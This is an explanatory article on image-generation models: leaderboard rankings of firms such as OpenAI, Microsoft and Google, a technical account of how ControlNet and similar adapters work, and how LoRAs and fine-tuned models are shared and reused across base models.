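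Microsoft was the first rival to match GPT Image 2. In December 2025 its best model was 19th on Arena. Microsoft AI announced in *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) that MAI-Image-2.5 had entered in third place on 26 May 2026, and it reported second place for MAI-Image-2.6 on 10 August. In the Artificial Analysis ratings, Microsoft's first image model was 236 points behind the leading model at the time in November 2025. Its second was 115 behind in March, version 2.5 was 68 behind in June, and version 2.6 was 23 behind in August.

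In the ranking for art prompts that Arena (2026) published on 29 November, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 scored 1376 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 1375. Microsoft had taken about seven months to match GPT Image 2, which had set a record. But OpenAI had already released two versions of GPT Image 2.5 in September, and the stronger one, Sunburst, scored 1422 in the same ranking, 46 points above Microsoft's best model.

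A firm's lead can last longer than any one model's. Rivals matched GPT Image 2 within the year, but OpenAI stayed in front because it had already replaced the model. It may not be able to do this indefinitely. GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, tested at the medium setting, rated 1418 for art prompts, 4 points below the version before it. Microsoft gained 43 points between versions 2.6 and 2.7 of its model.

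Google has dropped back the furthest. It held first place in March 2026, but its newest model on the November art ranking, Nano Banana 2.1, was 13th with a score of 1274. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst should win about 70% of comparisons with it. Google lost the lead despite owning a large multimodal model and having an enormous user base. Microsoft, which a year earlier had neither a strong image model nor a place in the top ten, passed it.

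Black Forest Labs, the last specialist firm to hold first place, has released two models since the September snapshot. The first, the open-weight FLUX 3 Image Klein, ranked top in Black Forest Labs' own tests, 91 points above the firm's earlier FLUX.2 klein 9B. Artificial Analysis rated that earlier model at 941 in September, so Klein would score about 1032, close to the 1035 of Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open-weight model at the time. This estimate is rough because it combines votes from two different groups of people, but it suggests that Klein is about as good as Qwen-Image-2.1 and does not close much of the gap to OpenAI. Klein's main advance is its smaller size, with 38% fewer weights than the earlier model.

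The second, FLUX 3.1 Image, came out on 3 December 2026. Black Forest Labs reports that it ranks 14 places above FLUX 3 Image in an outside ranking and now scores above Nano Banana 2.1. Several models from OpenAI, Microsoft and others also score above Nano Banana 2.1, so this result puts FLUX 3.1 among the better models but does not show that it leads. The number of places gained can also mislead, because ratings are crowded in the middle of the table. In September, the 14 places from 18th to 32nd spanned 20 points, while the 14 places below first spanned 116. Companies can license the weights of FLUX 3.1, but the public cannot download them, so its release does not advance open-weight models.

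### What the votes leave out

Artificial Analysis picks the models and the prompts. It began in 2024 with 14 models, chosen for "industry significance" and on performance tests it did not describe. Firms that do not sell access through an API are harder to include. The September snapshot has three Midjourney models, the newest of them an early version of v7 from April 2025 with fewer than 2,000 votes. These rankings therefore do not reflect any improvement Midjourney has made since then.

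New models often score too high at first. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 tied for second place with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in June, but by September it was 28th, 85 points below OpenAI's model. On Arena, GPT Image 1.5 led Google's best model by 29 points on the day it entered in December 2025. By February the lead was 11 points, though Google's ratings had hardly moved, according to the copy of the rankings in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores as preliminary for models that companies tested anonymously on the site before release, until enough people have voted on the public version. Firms tend to announce their ranking in the first days, when it is least reliable.

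Changes in method also affect the scores. In the past fifteen months Arena has started removing votes from people with abnormal voting patterns, filtering out vague prompts and counting votes from its agent mode, where an AI agent generates the pictures during a longer task. Each change is reasonable but makes it harder to compare margins from different months.

A model's rating also depends on how it is run. Artificial Analysis lists HunyuanImage 3.0 twice, at 985 through Tencent's cloud service and at 944 for the version marked as open-weight. The 41-point difference is as large as the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model in February 2025. If the higher rating is the better measure of what the weights can do, the gap in September 2025 was 43 points rather than 84.

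Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open-weight model on Arena's art ranking, trails the leader by about 200 points, so the leader should win about three comparisons in four. Arena's summary describes the model as having "86% of the frontier score", but this percentage is a poor measure of the gap because it depends on where the scale starts. With the same votes, adding 1,000 points to every model's score would raise it to 92%, and subtracting 1,000 would lower it to 53%.

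Even a perfectly measured rating would combine many different preferences into one number. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena by a Chinese technology news site, warns that the scores reflect taste, not absolute ability. Seedream 5.5, ByteDance's newest model, was 11th on Arena's overall image ranking that week and ninth for art prompts. Artificial Analysis lets anyone who has voted 30 times see a ranking based on their own choices, which is useful only because people's preferences differ.

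Disagreement about which model is best probably grows as models improve. Weak models are easy to rank because they draw six fingers or misspell signs, mistakes the best models now make much less often. In *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026), published by the image company Everypixel, thirteen production professionals compared leading models and found no overall winner. They rated GPT Image 2 highly for precise commercial work but found it slow. It ranked above real photographs overall, but when the testers compared the two directly, the difference was too small to be statistically clear.

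Thirteen people are a small panel, and Everypixel sells image-making tools, so the result is only suggestive. But the panel's choices depended on the next step in the work and had little to do with rank. For trying out ideas quickly they recommended FLUX.2 klein, an open-weight model whose larger version was 79th on Artificial Analysis in September. They preferred Qwen Image 2 for controlled editing and FLUX.2 pro for detailed finishing.

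## How ControlNet works and why it needs the weights

Since early 2023, people with an open-weight model have been able to use adapters to put a dancer in the pose a choreographer drew, or to redecorate a room while keeping its walls. Leaderboard votes do not measure this kind of control. ControlNet, which many later researchers have built on, came from Stanford University, not from Stability AI, whose model it controls.

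### What a prompt cannot fix

A prompt can ask for a dancer with one arm raised, but it cannot easily fix the angle of the elbow or where each foot goes. In *T2I-Adapter*, a paper from Peking University, Tencent and others, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that Stable Diffusion failed on prompts such as "A car with flying wings" and "Iron Man with bunny ears". They argued that the model could draw such things but that text gave it too little guidance about structure. When they also supplied a guide picture through an adapter, the same model, with its weights unchanged, drew them plausibly. On this view, the adapter only learns to connect the guide to things the model can already draw.

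Before such adapters, the obvious way to add a guide was to train the whole model further. Stability AI did this for a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that follows depth maps, which record how far each point in a scene is from the camera. It added an input channel for the map and continued training all the weights. Zhang and colleagues saw problems with this method for people outside large companies. Few of them have a computing cluster, and datasets for a specific task often have fewer than 100,000 pictures, about 50,000 times fewer than LAION-5B. A large model trained on so few pictures may memorise them and forget some of what it knew. The resulting model also handles only one kind of guide, and that ability is hard to transfer to other people's versions of the model.

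### A frozen model and a trainable copy

ControlNet leaves the original model unchanged and trains a copy of part of it. The training data are captioned pictures, each paired with a guide made by software. For the edge version, Zhang and colleagues ran a Canny edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines, over 3 million captioned pictures from the internet. Other programs produced depth maps, stick figures of people's poses, and segmentation maps, which colour each region by what it contains. The ControlNet learns the reverse, producing a picture from the guide and the caption.

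For Stable Diffusion the method has four steps:

1. Freeze the base model, so that training cannot change its weights.
2. Copy part of it. Stable Diffusion's U-Net has 12 encoder blocks, which shrink the grid, one middle block, and 12 decoder blocks, which enlarge it again. The copy contains the encoder blocks and the middle block, starts with the same weights as the original, and can be trained.
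3. Feed the guide to the copy. A small network of four layers shrinks the guide from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 positions, the size of the latent. The program adds the result to the noisy latent and gives the sum to the copy, while the frozen model receives the noisy latent alone.
4. Join the two. The encoder normally passes its intermediate results straight across to the decoder through 12 "skip connections". The program adds the copy's outputs to these 12 and to the output of the middle block.

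Every connection goes through a zero convolution. At each position in the grid, this layer multiplies the numbers stored there by its weights and adds a constant. The weights and the constant all start at zero.

For one block of the network, the whole arrangement fits in a line. Let $x$ be the block's input, $\Theta$ its frozen weights, and $F(x;\Theta)$ its normal output. Let $c$ be the guide after shrinking, $\Theta_c$ the weights of the copy, and $Z$ a zero convolution with weights $\Theta_{z1}$ or $\Theta_{z2}$. The new output is

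$$y_c = F(x;\Theta) + Z\big(F(x + Z(c;\Theta_{z1});\Theta_c);\Theta_{z2}\big)$$

The first term is what the base model would have produced without the guide, and the second is a correction from the copy, which takes the guide as input.

Training minimises the same squared error as for the base model, with the guide as an additional input, and adjusts only the copy, the small network and the zero convolutions. Because the original encoder is frozen, training skips half of the usual calculations for updating the original model. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, each training step needed about 23% more memory and 34% more time than a step of training Stable Diffusion alone.

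A copy takes more computing power than a small new network would, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether it was worth using. They built a ControlNet-lite, which replaces each copied block with a single layer, and gave both versions a scribble of a house with four kinds of prompt: a full description of the house, a request for high quality only, an empty prompt, and the words "delicious cake". The full ControlNet worked with all four. The lite version failed when the prompt was empty or vague, because it could not recognise the house from the scribble alone. The copy had the advantage of starting from an encoder already trained on billions of pictures. Zhang and colleagues had also replaced half of the captions with empty text during training, so that the copy had to learn to recognise objects from the guide.

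This skill can also cause errors. In one of the paper's examples, the copy mistook an outline for fields seen from the air, and the prompt "a glass of water" could not correct the mistake.

### Why a layer of zeros can still learn

When all the weights in both zero convolutions are zero, the inner one adds nothing to $x$ and the outer one turns the copy's output into zero. The second term is then zero, so $y_c = F(x;\Theta)$ and the model generates the same images as it would without the ControlNet.

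It may seem that such a layer could never learn, because multiplying by zero would also wipe out the signal that tells the weights how to change. The project's own answer to this objection, copied on Hugging Face's *FAQs*, uses a layer with one weight, $y = wx + b$. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial w} = x, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial b} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = w$$

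The gradient of the layer's output with respect to the weight $w$ is the input $x$, so $w$ can change even when it starts at zero. Suppose $w = b = 0$, the input is 2, and the correct output is 1. The layer outputs $y = 0$, and the squared error $(y-1)^2$ has a slope of $2(0-1)\times 2 = -4$ with respect to $w$ and $-2$ with respect to $b$. With a learning rate of 0.05, one training step moves $w$ to 0.2 and $b$ to 0.1. The layer now outputs $0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 = 0.5$, halfway to the target.

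The third derivative, $\partial y/\partial x = w$, is zero at the start, so the layers before the zero convolution don't learn on the first step. In a ControlNet, the outer zero convolution changes first. The copy and the inner zero convolution begin to learn on the next step, once the outer weights are no longer zero.

Starting the joining layers at zero protects the copy as well as the picture. When Zhang and colleagues gave these layers random starting weights instead, the results fell to about the level of ControlNet-lite. They concluded that the random noise had destroyed the copy's inherited ability early in training.

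The zeros also cause what Zhang and colleagues call "sudden convergence". The model draws good pictures throughout training, but for thousands of steps they don't follow the guide. Then, usually between steps 5,000 and 10,000, they abruptly start to follow it. In their example, where the guide was an outline of an apple, this happened at step 6,133, and a test 33 steps earlier still showed no control. Someone training a ControlNet at home could easily give up just before it works.

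### Several guides and other people's models

Because each ControlNet only adds a correction, people can use several at once by adding the corrections together. One can supply the pose of a figure and another the outline of the room, and neither needs further training. Mou and colleagues' adapters can be combined in the same way, and the user can set a weight for each to control how strongly it counts. People still combine ControlNets this way. *Beyond Edge Maps* (2026) describes a system for turning maps into satellite pictures that attaches two ControlNet branches of the original design to one frozen U-Net, one for the street map and one for a wavelet transform of the image data.

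Users can also choose how long the guide applies. If they switch the ControlNet off for the last half of the denoising steps, the picture keeps the general idea of the guide but not its exact shape. They can also combine an edge ControlNet with a mask to redraw one part of a picture with a pen.

A ControlNet trained on Stable Diffusion also works on many versions of the model that other people have fine-tuned. Zhang and colleagues attached theirs, without retraining, to two community models, Comic Diffusion and Protogen 3.4. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not the arrangement of its blocks, so the ControlNet's connections still fit, and the values passing through them stay similar enough for its corrections to work. One person's pose control could therefore work with thousands of other people's styles. However, Zhang and colleagues showed only example pictures and did not measure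 how much control was lost.

### The 2023 experiments

The first test compared ControlNet with other ways of turning sketches into pictures. Zhang and colleagues took 20 hand-drawn sketches that none of the models had seen and ran each through five methods. These included PITI, an earlier model that turns sketches into pictures, and Sketch-Guided Diffusion, which steers a diffusion model towards a sketch as it generates the image and was run at two strengths. Twelve people, two of them professionals with knowledge of art or design, then ranked the five results for each sketch from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), once for quality and once for faithfulness to the sketch.

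| Method | Average rank for quality | Average rank for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| ControlNet | 4.22 | 4.28 |
| ControlNet-lite | 3.93 | 4.09 |
| Sketch-Guided Diffusion, default strength | 3.21 | 2.31 |
| Sketch-Guided Diffusion, high strength | 2.52 | 3.28 |
| PITI | 1.10 | 1.02 |

With Sketch-Guided Diffusion, a stronger pull towards the sketch made the pictures more faithful to it but lower in quality. ControlNet came first on both measures. Its margin over its lite version was small, at 0.29 for quality and 0.19 for faithfulness, and the ranks varied by more than that. Twelve people ranking 20 groups should have produced 240 rankings of each kind, but Zhang and colleagues report 100. They also used their own reconstruction of Sketch-Guided Diffusion, a rival's method, and it may not have been as good as the original.

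The second test was automated. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures from the segmentation maps of ADE20K, a collection of hand-labelled photographs. They then ran OneFormer, a program that labels the regions of a picture, on the results and measured how far the new labels overlapped with the original maps, with 1 meaning perfect overlap. OneFormer makes mistakes even on the real photographs and scored 0.58 on them, which sets a practical ceiling. ControlNet scored highest at 0.35, about 60% of that ceiling, followed by ControlNet-lite at 0.32 and three earlier methods at between 0.21 and 0.31.

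The depth test bears most directly on whether outsiders can match a company. Stability AI had trained its depth version of Stable Diffusion 2 on more than 12 million pictures, using thousands of GPU-hours on a cluster of A100s. Zhang and colleagues trained a depth ControlNet for the same generation of Stable Diffusion on 200,000 pictures, in five days, on a single Nvidia RTX 3090Ti, a graphics card made for gaming. They showed their 12 participants 100 labelled pictures from each model, then asked them which model had made each of 200 new pictures. The participants' average precision was 0.52, where guessing would give about 0.5.

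This result is strong evidence that a controlled model can be cheap to make if the base model already exists. It is much weaker evidence about quality, since both models used versions of Stable Diffusion 2 and would be expected to produce similar pictures. The participants also did not judge which model followed the depth map more closely. The rival model was Stability AI's own, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare ControlNet with DALL-E 2 or Midjourney, the leading closed models at the time.

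ControlNet also did not improve the base model's pictures. On an automatic score for attractiveness, Stable Diffusion got 6.32 on its own and 6.31 with a segmentation ControlNet. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a set of real ones, so lower is better. Stable Diffusion scored 6.09 and ControlNet 15.27. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading too much into the FID gap, because a ControlNet that had no effect would get the better score of 6.09.

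Mou and colleagues seem to report the opposite, an FID of 16.78 with a segmentation guide against 24.68 with text alone. But their guides came from the same collection of photographs they used for the comparison, so the adapter was in effect given the layouts of the images it was scored against. Neither result shows that an adapter makes a weak model draw well. With a ControlNet, Stable Diffusion 1.5 can put a figure closer to the right pose, but the picture quality will be about the same.

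### Why an API is not enough

Training or using a ControlNet takes three kinds of access that the usual paid interface to a closed model does not give.

A developer needs the model's weights to make the copy. Without them, the copy would have to be trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues compared ControlNet with ControlNet-lite and showed how much the inherited encoder contributes.

To use the ControlNet, the developer has to add the ControlNet's outputs at 13 places inside the image model at every denoising step, 20 to 50 times per picture. An API accepts a prompt, and often reference pictures, and returns an image only after all the steps are finished.

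To train it, the developer needs gradients, which show how a small change in the copy's output would change the final error. The computer finds them by working backwards from the error through the frozen decoder, layer by layer. This calculation requires the decoder's weights, even though they stay fixed. For developers with at least a million examples and eight A100s, Zhang and colleagues suggest unlocking the base model after about 50,000 steps and training everything together, which changes the base model's own weights.

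Methods that avoid training still need access to the model's internals. *FreeControl* (2025) takes a picture's structure from the model's attention layers in one step and uses it to guide a new picture, with no adapter to train. An ordinary API doesn't expose those layers either. A customer could generate a hundred pictures with a closed model, run an edge detector on each and keep the closest match, but this gets expensive, and none may be close enough if the pose is complicated.

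The owner of a closed model has the weights, so it can train any control it likes and sell it as a feature, but nobody else can add one. Stability AI released its weights, so it did not have to foresee that people would want to control images with stick figures, or decide that the market was large enough. Zhang and colleagues trained that control on 200,000 pictures in about 300 hours of A100 GPU time. Their quickest control to train, which uses maps of which way surfaces face, took 25,452 pictures and 100 hours.

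### Lighter and stricter adapters

Several groups kept the frozen model but changed what they attached to it. Mou and colleagues' adapter is much smaller than a copied encoder, with about 77 million weights in a file of about 300 megabytes. It turns the guide into features at four sizes and adds them to the encoder's features. The adapter runs only once per picture, whereas a ControlNet runs at every denoising step, so the adapter cannot adjust to the stage that denoising has reached. Mou and colleagues found that a guide has most of its effect early, when the model settles the main content, so they trained the adapter mostly on the early steps. Training finished within three days on four older data-centre chips.

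Mou and colleagues' smaller adapter follows the guide less closely than ControlNet does. Li and colleagues measured how well the pictures matched their segmentation maps on ADE20K. On a scale of 0 to 100, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 12.61 with the adapter and 32.55 with ControlNet.

*IP-Adapter* (2023) describes how to guide the model with a reference picture, which shows what the result should contain or look like rather than where things should go. Stable Diffusion takes in a prompt through cross-attention layers, and the adapter adds a second cross-attention layer beside each one for the reference picture's features. The text layers are unchanged, so a user can combine a picture with a prompt. The adapter has about 22 million weights and, like ControlNet, works on other models fine-tuned from the same base model.

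*ControlNet++* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Central Florida and ByteDance, was the most direct attempt to make ControlNet follow its guide more closely. It points out that ordinary training checks only whether the model has removed the right noise, not whether the finished picture matches the guide. *ControlNet++* adds that check. After the model makes a picture from a segmentation map, a second program extracts a segmentation map from that picture, and training reduces the difference between the two maps.

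Done naively, this needs far too much memory. A picture takes about 50 denoising steps, and training has to store the calculations for each, at about 6.8 gigabytes a step, or 340 gigabytes for one picture. Li and colleagues instead added a little noise to a real training picture, which partly spoils its match with the guide. They then had the model remove the noise in a single step and ran the check on the result. They did this only with small amounts of noise, because removing heavy noise in a single step gives a badly distorted picture.

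With this training the segmentation score rose from 32.55 to 43.64, against 50.7 for real photographs, and the average error on depth maps fell from 35.90 to 28.32. For segmentation and depth, Li and colleagues used a weaker program to train the model and a stronger one to score it, so that the model could not score well just by learning the scoring program's quirks. The results depend heavily on the quality of the training program. With the weakest one they tried, the segmentation score was only 31.96, slightly below that of plain ControlNet.

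They also used the generated pictures to train another program that labels regions of an image. Adding ControlNet's pictures to the real photographs did not improve the program, which scored 34.08 with them and 34.11 without. Pictures from the stricter version raised its score by 1.76 points. A ControlNet picture may look right to a person but stray too far from its guide to be useful as training data.

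Li and colleagues' figures give only mixed support to their conclusion that a stronger base model does not give better control. A ControlNet on the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) had a higher error on depth maps than one on Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 40.00 against 35.90. But the SDXL ControlNet was not made by Zhang and colleagues, and Mou and colleagues' adapter did better on SDXL than on the older model. The safer conclusion is that a firm can be well ahead in picture quality without being ahead in precise control, because the two depend on different training.

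### What happens when the base model changes

The ControlNet design can move to a new base model, but a trained ControlNet usually cannot. *X-Adapter* (Ran, Cun and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using the change from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL. The new model's layers have different sizes, so the place where an adapter used to attach may no longer exist. The new model also has its own latent space, so the same grid of numbers stands for a different picture. Finally, the trainable half of a ControlNet is a copy of the old model's encoder, and nothing in the new model matches it.

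The direct remedy is to train every ControlNet again. Ran and colleagues count more than ten in the ControlNet family alone. The eleven that Zhang and colleagues list took about 2,600 hours on A100s and 800 on gaming cards. Newer models can require much more training time. In *CCM*, a report from Alibaba and several universities and companies, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) spent about 160 A100-days, or 3,840 hours, on each ControlNet for a model that works at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each one therefore took more hours than Zhang and colleagues' whole set.

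Ran and colleagues tried to avoid retraining the old adapters for SDXL. They kept a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 running beside SDXL, attached the old adapters to it, and trained only a few connecting layers that translate the old model's features for SDXL. They trained these layers once for all the old adapters, using 300,000 pictures and four A100s. In a user study with scores from 1 to 5, quality rose from 3.23 for the old model to 4.46, while faithfulness to the guide fell from 4.21 to 3.92. An automatic measure of faithfulness fell from 0.33 to 0.27. People could therefore combine most of the old control with higher quality, but they had to run both models.

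*Ctrl-Adapter* (2024) describes another bridge that does not need to load the old model. It also starts from the large public collection of ControlNets for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

A ControlNet can work less well after the model it was trained for changes, even if the architecture stays the same. Developers often speed up a model by distillation, training it to finish in a few steps instead of 50. In *SDXL-Lightning* (2024), a fast version of SDXL worked with existing edge and depth ControlNets, though quality dropped somewhat with fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues found worse problems with consistency models, another type of few-step model. The old ControlNets passed on the general layout but often produced unrealistic pictures, and one meant to fill in a masked area changed parts of the picture outside it.

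Reuse on community models has become less reliable too. *FreeControl* reports that ControlNets for FLUX often give distorted pictures on fine-tuned versions of the model, or when the user also loads a LoRA. Its explanation is that a ControlNet depends on the internal features of the exact model it trained with, and fine-tuning shifts them. The evidence is a set of pictures comparing ControlNet with the paper's own method, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that Zhang and colleagues' two examples from 2023 made reuse look easier than it is.

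### Versions for transformer models

The open-weight models that followed, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, use transformers, which lack a U-Net's skip connections. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), developers have adapted the central idea to transformer blocks. *A Practical Investigation of Spatially-Controlled Image Generation with Transformers* (2025) describes a version in which a trainable copy of the model processes the guide, and connecting layers that start at zero add its results to each layer of the original. Every piece of the picture then needs a matching piece of guide, which roughly doubles the computation. The study also tested a second kind of adapter, which lets the picture's tokens look up information in the guide's tokens through attention instead of adding to the original's features. Developers still face the choice that Zhang and colleagues faced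 in 2023, between protecting the model and controlling it tightly. In the study, adapters preserved the base model's quality when training data were limited, but the pictures followed the guide less closely than when all the weights were trained.

Much recent work tries to reduce the computation or training data needed for control. *NanoControl* (2025) proposes a lightweight alternative to the copied branch for FLUX-type models. *Universal Few-Shot Spatial Control for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method for learning a new kind of guide from a handful of examples. The method still uses a frozen model, a copied encoder and joining layers that start at zero, but it trains only a small part of the copy for each new guide. It works on both U-Nets and transformers.

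By 2026 precision had improved a lot. In *PixelControl*, a paper from the University of California, San Diego, Adobe Research and Nanyang Technological University, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the remaining error to latent compression. This step reduces the computing power Stable Diffusion needs, but it discards fine detail, so a thin outline or a small object in the guide can disappear. They therefore used a frozen model with 1.3 billion weights that works directly on pixels. Like ControlNet, their adapter adds its corrections through layers that start at zero. For depth and segmentation maps, it makes the corrections up to three times as strong where the guide changes sharply, such as at the edge of an object. Like Li and colleagues, they also trained it to reproduce the guide, and they compared the guide with its reproduction at four resolutions to account for both the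 overall layout and the small details.

The test compared seven methods on 2,000 pictures held out of training. The table shows how closely the results matched each type of guide, and 1 is a perfect match in every column. OminiControl and PixelPonder have no segmentation version.

| Method | Depth (correlation) | Segmentation (overlap) | Edges (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelControl | 0.943 | 0.594 | 0.712 |
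| PixelPonder | 0.905 | – | 0.321 |
| AnyControl | 0.831 | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| UniControlNet | 0.671 | 0.292 | 0.552 |
| OminiControl | 0.671 | – | 0.485 |
| ControlNet | 0.559 | 0.350 | 0.493 |
| Ctrl-Adapter | 0.476 | 0.354 | 0.347 |

PixelPonder and OminiControl both run on FLUX.1, which has 12 billion weights, about nine times as many as Lin and colleagues' base model, yet neither matched PixelControl on any guide. This fits the earlier sign that a bigger or better model does not automatically bring control. The comparison favours PixelControl in one respect, because its training rewards the kind of match that the test measures and the original ControlNet's does not. Lin and colleagues could compare only methods with public code and weights, so the table contains no closed model.

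The best older method depends on the type of guide. PixelPonder came second on depth and last on edges, while the original ControlNet, which is more than three years old, beat four of the other six methods on edges.

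## Fine-tuned versions and the communities around base models

ControlNets are a small part of what people build on open-weight models. Between November 2022 and January 2025, people published 232,164 files on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and 94% of them were adapters, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). About 4% were complete models. Most adapters on such sites are LoRAs. The Google memo of 2023 described this work as a growing stock that no company could match. Whether the stock really grows depends on what happens to these files when people change base models.

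### What a LoRA changes

For a frozen weight matrix $W$ and a LoRA's two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, give the corrected weights as

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, then $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. Training adjusts $r(d_{in}+d_{out})$ numbers instead of $d_{in} \times d_{out}$.

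A 1,280 by 1,280 matrix has 1,638,400 numbers. A rank-8 LoRA for it has $8 \times (1280 + 1280) = 20{,}480$, or one-eightieth as many, and a rank-16 LoRA has 40,960. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63,288 image LoRAs on one large hosting site for the UK AI Security Institute. Rank 16 was the most common, used in nearly half of the LoRAs whose rank they could read.

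Africa and colleagues also give a simplified picture of what the two matrices do. At rank 1 the correction is a column $w$ times a row $a^\top$, scaled by a strength $\gamma$. For an input $x$ it adds

$$\Delta W x = \gamma\,(a^\top x)\,w$$

The row $a$ detects the cue, because $a^\top x$ is large when the input resembles the cue and zero when it is unrelated. The LoRA then adds the column $w$ to the layer's output, and $w$ can encode something like the look of a particular face. Some of the layers a LoRA changes take the prompt's words as input, so the cue can be a single word. A rank-8 LoRA has eight such pairs for each matrix it changes.

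DreamBooth, a method that Google researchers published in 2022, concerns the training pictures and captions rather than the matrices. The user collects a few photographs of one dog, for example, and captions them with a rare word that has no established meaning in the model, so that training links the word to that dog. The full recipe adds ordinary pictures of dogs to keep the model from drawing every dog as that one. People can train either the whole model or a LoRA this way.

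Few people who share LoRAs follow the whole recipe. Africa and colleagues found detailed training records for 13,224 of the LoRAs they studied, and only 22 combined a rare word with the extra pictures. Looser trigger words are common. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied 23,947 shared models, nearly all LoRAs, whose makers advertise them for material that hosting sites restrict, most of it sexual. About 77% came with trigger words, most often "1girl". In a test of 170 of these models, the trigger words raised average picture quality from 3.83 to 4.00 out of 5 but lowered the match to the prompt from 2.91 to 2.66. This is only a rough sign that a LoRA pulls pictures towards its own subject even when the user wants something else, because a language model did the scoring and the prompts asked for restricted material.

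Merging needs no training at all. Someone takes two models with the same layout and averages their weights, number by number:

$$W_{merged} = \lambda W_1 + (1-\lambda) W_2$$

*FLUX.1 Merged Models*, a set of files on Hugging Face, blends the fast FLUX.1 schnell with the slower and better FLUX.1 dev. At a ratio of 10 to 1 in favour of schnell, schnell's weight $\lambda$ is about 0.91, and the maker recommends 4 to 8 denoising steps. At 4 to 1, the maker recommends 8 to 16 steps or more. Both parents' licences apply, so a merge with FLUX.1 dev comes under its non-commercial terms. People can also merge a LoRA into a full model by adding its update $BA$ to the model's weights $W$ once and saving the sum.

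### Where people share and combine them

Civitai opened in late 2022. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), its advantage over general model sites was that each model had a large thumbnail of the pictures it made, so visitors could choose by eye. Hugging Face hosts models of every kind, and many uploaders record which model theirs was derived from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses those records to arrange 1.86 million models into family trees with base models at the roots.

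Many people run the files in ComfyUI, a free program in which the user draws a diagram of the steps. One box loads the base model, others load LoRAs or a ControlNet, and another enlarges the result. The user can share the diagram, so anyone with the same files can repeat the process.

Most LoRAs never reach the public. Civitai also trains LoRAs for its users, 868,069 of them a month according to a case study by the cloud firm Runpod that *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites. People published an average of about 8,600 files a month on the site up to January 2025. Runpod rents out GPUs and has reason to pick an impressive figure, but even if the true number were a tenth of that, people would be keeping the great majority for themselves or discarding them.

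Public fine-tuned versions often build on one another. Realistic Vision, a community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for lifelike portraits, had 1.6 million downloads on Civitai by mid-2025, according to *LoRAShield* (2025). Researchers have made tens of thousands of LoRAs for Realistic Vision, each trained to draw one invented face. *Adapters as Data* (2026) describes experiments on how one LoRA can turn into another, using 8,192 LoRAs from a collection of 64,974. The comparison works only because these LoRAs all modify the same underlying weights.

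### Counts by base model

Three recent surveys count shared adapters and models by base model, and their results differ sharply. *ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) covers 242,118 LoRAs from Civitai, with data up to January 2025. Africa and colleagues do not name the site they surveyed. Wang and colleagues searched eight sites for restricted material, and 22,135 of the models they found listed a base model. The SDXL column includes Pony, Illustrious and NoobAI, which are large community retrainings of SDXL.

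| Survey | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL family | FLUX | Qwen-Image | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, to January 2025 | 41% | 43% | 9% | – | – |
| One unnamed site, 2026 | 4.0% | 18.5% | 68.7% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Eight sites, restricted material, to May 2026 | 21.7% (all 1.x and 2.x) | 64.4% | 8.9% | 0.7% | 3.7% |

The rows cover different sites and kinds of model, so they don't show a trend over time. FLUX has more than two-thirds of the LoRAs in one 2026 survey and less than a tenth in the other. Communities with different interests seem to have settled on different base models, with no firm's model first everywhere.

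The counts also include repeated work. Wang and colleagues count each version of a model and each copy on another site separately. The 64,974 face LoRAs cover only 9,256 faces.

Adapters far outnumber other changes to base models in Hugging Face's tallies. In October 2024, less than three months after its release, FLUX.1 dev had 6,168 adapters and 214 fine-tuned versions, according to its Hugging Face page, which Black Forest Labs maintains. SDXL's base model had 1,205 fine-tuned versions by August 2026, according to the page for one of them, *LocalImageGen SDXL Base 1.0 FP16*, dtaddis's conversion of SDXL for the Unity game engine.

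### What survives a change of base model

Work accumulates within the SDXL family. Wang and colleagues found 14,246 models in it, and only 1,341 build directly on SDXL. The other 91% build on Pony, Illustrious or NoobAI, all versions of SDXL that earlier volunteers had trained further.

Add-ons don't always work well even across models with the same architecture. Civitai and TensorArt, another sharing site, list Pony and Illustrious as separate base models, although both use SDXL's. A LoRA made for one will load on the other but may work poorly, because heavy retraining has changed what the surrounding weights do. ControlNets can also work poorly on fine-tuned versions of FLUX.

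A LoRA's matrices do not even fit a base model with a different architecture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents each word of a prompt as 768 numbers, and SDXL uses 2,048. In the layers that take in the prompt, a LoRA for the older model therefore has a matrix $A$ with 768 columns, which cannot multiply a list of 2,048 numbers. Africa and colleagues built a tool that reads a LoRA's subject from its weights, and had to train a separate version for each base model because of the same obstacle.

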